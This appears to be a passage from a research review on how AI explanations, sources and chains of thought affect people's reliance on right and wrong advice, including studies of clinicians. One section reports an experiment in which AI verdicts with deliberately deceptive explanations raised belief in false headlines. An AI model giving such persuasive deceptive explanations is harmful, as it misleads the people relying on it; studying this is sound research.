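| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

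People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three explanations did. In one, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with these three explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other explanations of wrong answers.

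### Deliberate deception

An AI adviser can make a fluent case for a false claim whether it is mistaken or lying. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such a case can move people's beliefs. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's.

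A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation strengthened these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest this is because the deceptive explanations were more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that people who are already right have less reason to change their ratings when an honest adviser agrees with them.

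Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason given in a deceptive explanation, even if true, would not have established the conclusion. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

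### Questions before the answer

An adviser can also make people more likely to accept its advice by asking clarifying questions first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each consulted an assistant about three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of its three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, a participant who needed a lock installed within a week might say they preferred to fit it themselves, and the assistant would then recommend a lock suited to self-installation that took two weeks to arrive.

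| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose almost as much for faulty recommendations (13 points) as for sound ones (15 points), so the effect was close to pure persuasion. Part of the rise may have been reasonable, because the assistant tailored its recommendations to the participants it had questioned. The other participants got randomly chosen options, so they had more reason to ask for changes.

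But better tailoring can't explain why people missed more errors on topics the assistant had asked about. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the error concerned one of those topics, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They also described the error less often in their requests for changes (23% of cases compared with 37%). Being asked about a topic seems to have convinced people that the assistant had dealt with it. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

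### Should users see the chain of thought?

Lack and colleagues argue that products should not offer a language model's chain of thought as an explanation, because it encourages users to defer to the model. A typical chain reads like a person thinking aloud, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", so the system seems able to reason and therefore to make judgements for the user. They argue that users let it do so if they also believe AI is more knowledgeable or objective than they are. The model's reasons then replace the user's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. Greater faithfulness would not solve this, since a chain can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer and still convince the reader.

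The paper reports no new experiment, and it describes part of its evidence as anecdotal. It cites research showing that chains of thought can misdescribe what produced an answer, and that other kinds of explanation can lead clinicians to give AI advice more weight without judging it more accurately. Lack and colleagues conjecture that the human-like form of a chain of thought makes deference possible, and that a belief in AI's superiority then causes it. They accept that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference.

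Some direct evidence suggests that people mistake fluent text for a record of the model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, and four of those nine pointed to the step-by-step form. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this view.

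*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether chains of thought also make people accept wrong answers. In the study, 125 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right. Most participants could not solve the problems, so they relied on whatever accompanied the answer. The last two columns of the table give sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), both calculated from the acceptance rates. A more negative c means that people accept answers more readily.

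| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of chains of thought and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". The full chain raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw it were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments on both sides, although they accepted answers more readily. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers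 much more than of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the highest share of favourable ratings (83%), although a different model had written it afterwards. The real chain of thought got the lowest (56.5%). People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain helpful and 36% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). A confusing chain may therefore have helped people by making them more cautious.

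These results support Lack and colleagues' objection to presenting a chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer, but they don't support hiding it from users. Rationales can help people a great deal when they can check them, as they did with Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions. Lack and colleagues recommend relying on clinical studies instead, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Such studies can show whether an adviser is worth using and in which kinds of cases it tends to fail, but they give a physician little help when a recommendation looks wrong for a particular patient.

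### Remedies tested on people

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. The benefit was largest when participants thought they might solve the problem given more time. In those cases, people who saw both sides judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for people who saw only the answer. When participants said they already knew the solution, those who saw both sides did worse (62% against 80%), but there were few such cases. A model that argues equally well for any answer can also write a convincing case against a right one. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, adding a case for a second answer did not raise scores.

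Pointing out contradictions is promising but largely untested. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight them, but in their experiment people had to notice them unaided. The contradictions also occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more sceptical. Highlighting contradictions also can't catch wrong answers with consistent rationales, which are more persuasive.

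There is better evidence for linking to sources, although people seldom open the links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked, 24% if they ignored the links, and about 20% if there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. All the sources were also real and relevant, which isn't always true of a chatbot's citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer only weakly.

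Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the adviser is right. With Theta right half the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would answer about 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with an explanation added. Adding the explanation would improve people's accuracy once the adviser was right more than about 57% of the time, even though it makes people accept more of the wrong answers.

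People read more of the evidence when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could open two documents in the same window, and 64% of them opened both for every claim.

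| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Share who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who saw them opened less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may have kept the explanations from persuading people, but every group had that access, so the experiment can't confirm this. Making evidence easier to inspect doesn't always change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface but did not rely on it significantly less, perhaps partly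 because they had little time to edit its answers.

Explaining uncertainty in words did not significantly reduce the use of wrong verdicts, and some participants found these explanations contradictory. The certainty score had a clearer effect, with people using 62.6% of verdicts with high stated certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that confident verdicts were right no more often than unconfident ones, so the score influenced people without helping them choose which verdicts to use. An earlier experiment by Marusich and colleagues found that information about a model's uncertainty did improve decisions. Such information can help only if the model is right more often when it is more confident, and ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the law-school questions.

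## How professionals use explanations

Most of the experiments described so far used online volunteers, students or other lay people. Professionals know more about their field, which should help them recognise bad reasons. But they also work under time pressure, may be liable for mistakes, and have their own methods, which an explanation may not match. Much of the research on professionals comes from medicine.

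### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical training does not reliably protect doctors from bad advice, and explanations have done little to help. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed patients from short written cases. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that systematically biased AI recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that image-based explanations did not undo the harm.

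Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report a similar result from 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists rely less on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so flaws in an automatic technique can't account for the result.

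Explanations also did not increase the influence of AI advice on treatment. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 patients. For some patients, they saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that had influenced it most. The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the case alone, and by 85 ml an hour when it included an explanation. Because experts disagree about the right doses for sepsis, the study measured how much the advice changed prescriptions, not whether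 it improved them.

The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Several commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues argue that an AI may be valuable because it picks up patterns that doctors miss, but an explanation that cites such patterns is unlikely to convince them.

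The same group then used eye tracking in a more lifelike setting in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Ud Din et al., 2024). Physicians examined a mannequin in a simulation suite, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked them for a prescription. Some of the AI's advice was unsafe, but physicians paid no more attention to the explanations for unsafe advice than to those for safe advice. Explanations can't protect doctors from bad advice if doctors study the explanations only after becoming suspicious.

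### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

An average can hide large differences between professionals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each clinician judged 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of training images. It amounted roughly to saying, for example, that a fetus was about 30 weeks old because it looked like other fetuses of that age.

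The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also had explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Six clinicians did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, and four did worse. The table shows results for six of the ten clinicians.

| Change in average error | The clinician's comment on the explanations |
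|---|---|
| −7.1 days | Seeing where the model looked improved understanding and trust |
| −7.1 days | Showed where to look, but was sometimes "completely off" |
| −2.8 days | Had little influence, and some referred to completely different ages |
| +0.4 days | Not very useful, as proof of the model's accuracy would be enough |
| +4.4 days | Lost interest in the model and did not reveal its predictions |
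| +4.6 days | Interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate |

At least two of these changes coincided with a change in how often the clinician followed the model. The clinician in the first row agreed with it on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. For the clinician who lost interest, agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The model's error was only 9.4 days, so moving towards its estimates would normally improve accuracy even if the clinician learned nothing about the image from the explanation.

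Two other clinicians agreed with the model on every image in both stages, but their errors still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days, so the smallest changes mean little. Practice or chance could also explain part of the larger changes, because no clinician repeated the second stage without explanations.

The clinicians' age, experience and other characteristics known beforehand did not predict who would benefit. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved. This differs from the intensive-care study, where ratings did not predict behaviour, but ten people are too few to show which pattern is typical. Although the model had made their estimates much more accurate, the clinicians were less comfortable by the end with using such algorithms in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

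### Explanations as a second check

The most encouraging result on a realistic task comes from sleep medicine. Specialists diagnose sleep disorders partly by counting arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Counting them is slow, and experts often disagree. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professionals mark arousals in about twelve hours of recordings each. The professionals worked alone, with an AI that showed only its detections, or with a transparent version of the same AI. The AI's help was available either from the start or only after they had scored the recording themselves.

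Transparent help worked best as a check at the end, when the professionals' median performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better than with the opaque AI. This may be because they had already formed their own judgement and could use the explanation to examine specific disagreements. However, making people decide first did not raise overall accuracy in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

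The transparent version included confidence scores and the AI's decision threshold as well as feature attributions, so the benefit may not have come from the attributions. Kraft and colleagues also measured performance against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so moving closer to the AI tended to count as an improvement. Transparency and checking at the end both took more time. Most of the professionals preferred help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight said they would use the system with few or no changes.

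### Explanations written by language models

Language models can give doctors reasons in ordinary medical language, which avoids some of the problems with heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image challenge. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format. The table shows gains in percentage points. Its last column gives the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched a wrong one from the model. Where that share is a range, it varied with whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

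| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). But the model was also right on one more case when it gave its reasoning. Each case counted for 5% of a radiologist's score, so the more accurate diagnoses could account for much of the difference.

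Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an explanation's format from the effect of its correctness. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, but they found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The second check separates the effects more cleanly, but it discards the cases on which AI help made the most difference.

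They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw a single unexplained diagnosis. All the groups also remained less accurate than the model alone, and the model tested, GPT-4, is far behind current ones.

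Citations let a doctor check a model's answer against sources the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

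The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Physician judged at least one source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians usually accepted it, even if the answer was wrong. In signal detection terms, their criterion (reluctance to accept an answer) fell from about 0.9 without apparent support to about −0.6 with it, and their sensitivity (ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) fell from about 1.0 to 0.3.

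Chanda and colleagues treat this as a safety risk, and 15 abandoned right answers out of 23 is a poor result. But apparent support was also a useful signal. In the 144 decisions where a physician saw support, CORA was right in 121 (84%), while physicians ended up right in 101. They would have done better by always following CORA in these cases. Under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, accepting supported answers could therefore count as appropriate reliance, unless the resulting mistakes are unusually harmful.

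The study can't show what the citations added, because every physician who saw CORA's answer also saw its sources. It also doesn't show that the sources' support for CORA's answer caused physicians to switch to it. Physicians who had already accepted the answer might have rated its support more generously, although the researchers repeatedly told participants to rate support separately from correctness.

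*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four formats of explanation (decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text) with 22 general practitioners who used an AI's advice to diagnose lung conditions. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, found that decision trees took the least mental effort and spent the longest on flowcharts, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. They were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for a difference. No group saw advice without an explanation.

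### Why a review of imaging studies looks so favourable

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Among the studies that directly measured an outcome, they counted how many found a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
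| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review's 23 positive results out of 34 do not necessarily contradict Haag's pooled estimate that explanations add very little to advice alone, because not all the studies measured what explanations add. Some compared explained advice with unexplained advice, but others compared it with no AI at all, so any benefit from the prediction was counted as a benefit of the explanation.

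In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, then 87.7% with an AI prediction, and then 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The review counts this rise of 6 percentage points as a positive result, but 5.2 points came from the prediction, and the heatmap's further 0.8 was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

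Counting positive results also treats a tiny gain the same as a large one. Many of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. They rated only eight at low risk, and describe diagnostic results for three of these. One is the study of neurosurgeons. In another, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses. In the third, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. Another of the eight tested 118 medical non-experts instead of clinicians.

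In some comparisons, explained advice led to better results than unexplained advice. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate than radiologists who saw only the AI's output. However, those with heatmaps overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. Only six of the studies in the imaging review directly tested whether explanations protect against wrong advice. In one of them, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions.

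Ud Din and colleagues think that explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps, because they make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when participants saw similar cases, but there were only 16 participants. Few studies directly compare different kinds of explanation on the same task.

### Whether expertise makes a difference

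Explanations may help doctors with some knowledge of a task more than they help specialists, who often already know what an explanation points out. Nicolson et al. and Kraft et al. both cite work by Gaube et al. on reading X-rays, in which explanations helped doctors who were not experts in the task but did not significantly benefit experts.

Years of experience are a poor predictor of who will benefit from explanations. They did not predict how clinicians in the gestational-age study responded to explanations, and they had little or no relation to how closely the intensive-care doctors followed the AI. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the effects were broadly similar for radiologists with shorter and longer careers.

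One reason may be that experience in a profession is not the same as skill at the task in the experiment. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring its head, and none of those tested had been trained to judge it by eye. The estate agents misjudged apartment prices even though they were professionals. Results from such tasks may better reflect how people use advice on unfamiliar problems than how experts use it in their daily work.

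Less experienced doctors may benefit more from explanations but also find wrong ones harder to resist. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI errors that sound confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually easy to notice, for example because the doctor sounds unsure. When an AI's wrong answer sounds confident, a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

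### What clinicians ask for and when they look

In interviews, clinicians generally say they value explanations but don't want to read one every time. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The interviewees asked for short, optional explanations that show trends in vital signs and take account of the patient's history. They saw more need for explanations in complex cases and for junior staff than in routine decisions.

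The researchers also showed the clinicians two explanations of the same alert that listed different factors. These conflicts did not bother them much as long as the alert was right. Some pointed out that different evidence can support the same decision. Staff use such an alert mainly as a prompt to examine the patient, so they can act on it without settling which explanation is correct.

But every alert in these scenarios was accurate, whereas a nurse on a ward doesn't know in advance whether an alert is right. Conflicting explanations might matter more when the alert is false, or when the explanation is supposed to guide treatment.

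For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. The clinicians mainly wanted explanations when the AI disagreed with them. One said they would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they did not, but probably not if the two ratings matched.

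This habit saves time and directs attention to the cases where advice could change a decision. It also leads clinicians to skip the explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake.

The HIV clinicians also wanted to know what to do about a patient's risk. They could already see from the viral load that treatment was failing, and one said, "I need something to intervene on." Another reasoned that if an explanation attributed half of a patient's risk to a lack of transport, transport would be the first thing to fix. An ordinary feature attribution doesn't support that conclusion, because a feature can predict treatment failure without causing it. Arranging lifts to the clinic might help, but the attribution doesn't show that it would halve the risk.

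Counterfactual explanations can also mislead clinicians. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of a predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred a SHAP chart because it was easy to read, and they found simple if-then rules too superficial. They liked counterfactuals because these suggested what to do, but Haas and colleagues warn against reading them as treatment advice. Changing a blood value might lower the model's risk score without making the patient any healthier.

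### From interviews to hospital wards

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than the results of studies that measured their decisions, which have found smaller and less consistent benefits. In the imaging review, 20 of the 22 studies that directly measured clinical usefulness found that clinicians considered explanations useful. But people can misjudge how well they understand an explanation, as 27 ophthalmologists did when researchers compared their self-assessments with their actual comprehension of six kinds of AI output.

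Advice can have even less effect at work than in a vignette, where participants are there to evaluate an AI and have little else to do. While treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, the emergency physicians in the imaging review saw an AI's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They saw the predictions and heatmaps together, so the heatmaps alone may not explain the lack of effect. Emergency physicians can also examine the patient and order other tests, so an X-ray model may add little.

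Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that evaluated AI with explanations in real or nearly real clinical care. In one, conducted at three centres, an AI with real-time explanations significantly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. In another, which involved six hospitals and 46 clinicians, staff judged most explanations of fetal scans useful.

None of the 51 studies examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust an AI, or whether they stop reading its explanations. Rahman and colleagues interviewed intensive-care staff, who expected trust to depend on repeated use and accurate predictions. This suggests explanations matter most when a tool is new. If so, an experiment that introduces doctors to an AI and its explanations on the same day may overestimate how much attention they will pay to the explanations a year later.

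## Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Most of the explanations in these experiments supported a recommendation the adviser had already made. In 2023, Miller proposed that advisers should often leave out the recommendation. The user would choose an option to consider, and the adviser would give the evidence for and against it. Miller calls this evaluative AI.

Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then points out the strengths and weaknesses of your plan. At a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence that Prudence's approach works better, because people often prefer help that doesn't improve their decisions.

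### Miller's argument

The argument starts from how people make decisions. When they see something unexpected, such as a shadow on a radiograph, they think of possible causes, look for evidence about each, and accept, for now, the one that fits best. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abductive reasoning. Miller also draws on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then examine these one at a time. Good decision-makers look for evidence both for and against each option.

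According to Miller, a recommendation disrupts this process because people fixate on the recommended option. The accompanying explanation makes this worse because it covers only that option. Even a contrastive explanation of why a biopsy is better than a repeat scan gives no reasons for choosing the repeat scan. A physician who disagrees with the advice therefore gets no help testing her own idea.

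Miller concludes that an adviser should give evidence for and against whichever options the user wants to examine. The adviser can still filter out unlikely options. Cognitive forcing, such as making people wait for a recommendation, doesn't do this because the adviser still explains only the option it recommends.

One study that Miller cites supports only part of this conclusion. Trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to give people counter-evidence, but it doesn't show that the first idea has to be their own. An adviser that recommended a biopsy and listed the reasons against it might work just as well.

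Miller proposes giving evidence instead of a recommendation for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Bluster may be more useful when time is short or little is at stake.

### A session on the biopsy example

Miller's own example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three of seven possible diagnoses and lists evidence for and against the one the user selects. Applied to the lung nodule, a session might go like this:

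1. The adviser highlights three possible causes in alphabetical order, without probabilities: an active infection, cancer, and a scar from an old infection.
2. The physician suspects a scar and selects it. The adviser lists the patient's past tuberculosis as evidence for a scar, and the irregular border and growth since last year as evidence against.
3. She selects cancer. The growth, the border and thirty years of smoking count for it, and the patient's steady weight counts slightly against it.
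4. She wonders whether the growth is real, because the two hospitals used different scanners. She measures a nearby blood vessel on both scans and finds that its size has not changed, so she accepts the growth.
5. She orders a biopsy, and records the evidence that decided it and the options she rejected.

The adviser never recommends the biopsy. It also does not help weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against the harm of a missed cancer, and Miller accepts that evaluative AI does not support such judgements.

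*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version for skin lesions. The user uploads an image, selects a diagnosis, and sees which visual features count for or against it. On a test set of 140 images, the models that generate this evidence diagnosed about as accurately as the ordinary image models they were based on. The researchers did not test whether the tool helps doctors.

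### Weight of evidence

The skin-lesion tool needs a way to work out which side each feature supports and how strongly. It uses the weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, the weight is

log [ P(e given h) / P(e given not h) ].

The weight is positive if the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common either way. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes it as an adjustment to the log odds:

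log odds after the evidence = log odds before + weight of evidence.

Suppose the nodule has an irregular border in 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of patients without it. The ratio is 4, so finding an irregular border multiplies the odds of cancer by 4. A patient with a 30% risk has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The new odds are about 1.71, which is a risk of 63%.

| Finding | With cancer | Without cancer | Odds multiplied by | Weight (natural log) | Risk, starting from 30% |
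|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 80% | 20% | 4 | +1.39 | 63% |
| No irregular border | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | −1.39 | 10% |
| Calcium in the nodule | 30% | 60% | 1/2 | −0.69 | 18% |

If the patient has both an irregular border and calcium, and these findings are independent, the physician can add their weights. Together the findings double the odds, which raises the risk to 46%.

The weight doesn't depend on the starting risk, so physicians can combine it with their own estimate. A physician who puts the risk at 10% from talking to the patient would raise it to 31% after finding an irregular border. A risk score, by contrast, already includes the model's starting estimate.

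Adding weights can produce a badly wrong estimate when findings overlap. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the correct rule: calculate the weight of each new finding given the ones already counted. Suppose a second feature, a spiky outline, occurs in exactly the same patients as the irregular border. It adds no information, so the risk should stay at 63%. An adviser that treated the two as independent would multiply the odds by 4 twice and arrive at 87%.

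### Three experiments with different results

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of evidence improved decisions. They asked 302 online participants whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Participants divided 100 points between the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

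The table gives results for three groups. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Only the first group saw the AI's prediction, so for the other two, reliance means giving the same answer as the hidden prediction.

| | Prediction, with evidence about it | Evidence about the predicted price only | Evidence about all three prices |
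|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

In the middle group, hiding the prediction was enough to reduce overreliance, but it also led people to miss many right answers, and their scores did not improve. Scores improved only when people could compare the evidence for all three prices.

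In a follow-up, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those given evidence about all three prices used it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had about equally strong support. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house whose correct price was high, all the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and everyone chose medium.

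*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such gain. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
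| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group's setup was the closest to Miller's proposal, and that group had the worst average score, though the differences were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were noisy and the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.6 in the group that could request evidence. Some people may have let the AI's evidence replace their own thinking, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent.

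The third experiment, Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people made. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. This task stood in for a forensic analyst's decision about whether a suspect matches the evidence. Some participants worked alone, some explored evidence without a recommendation, and three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

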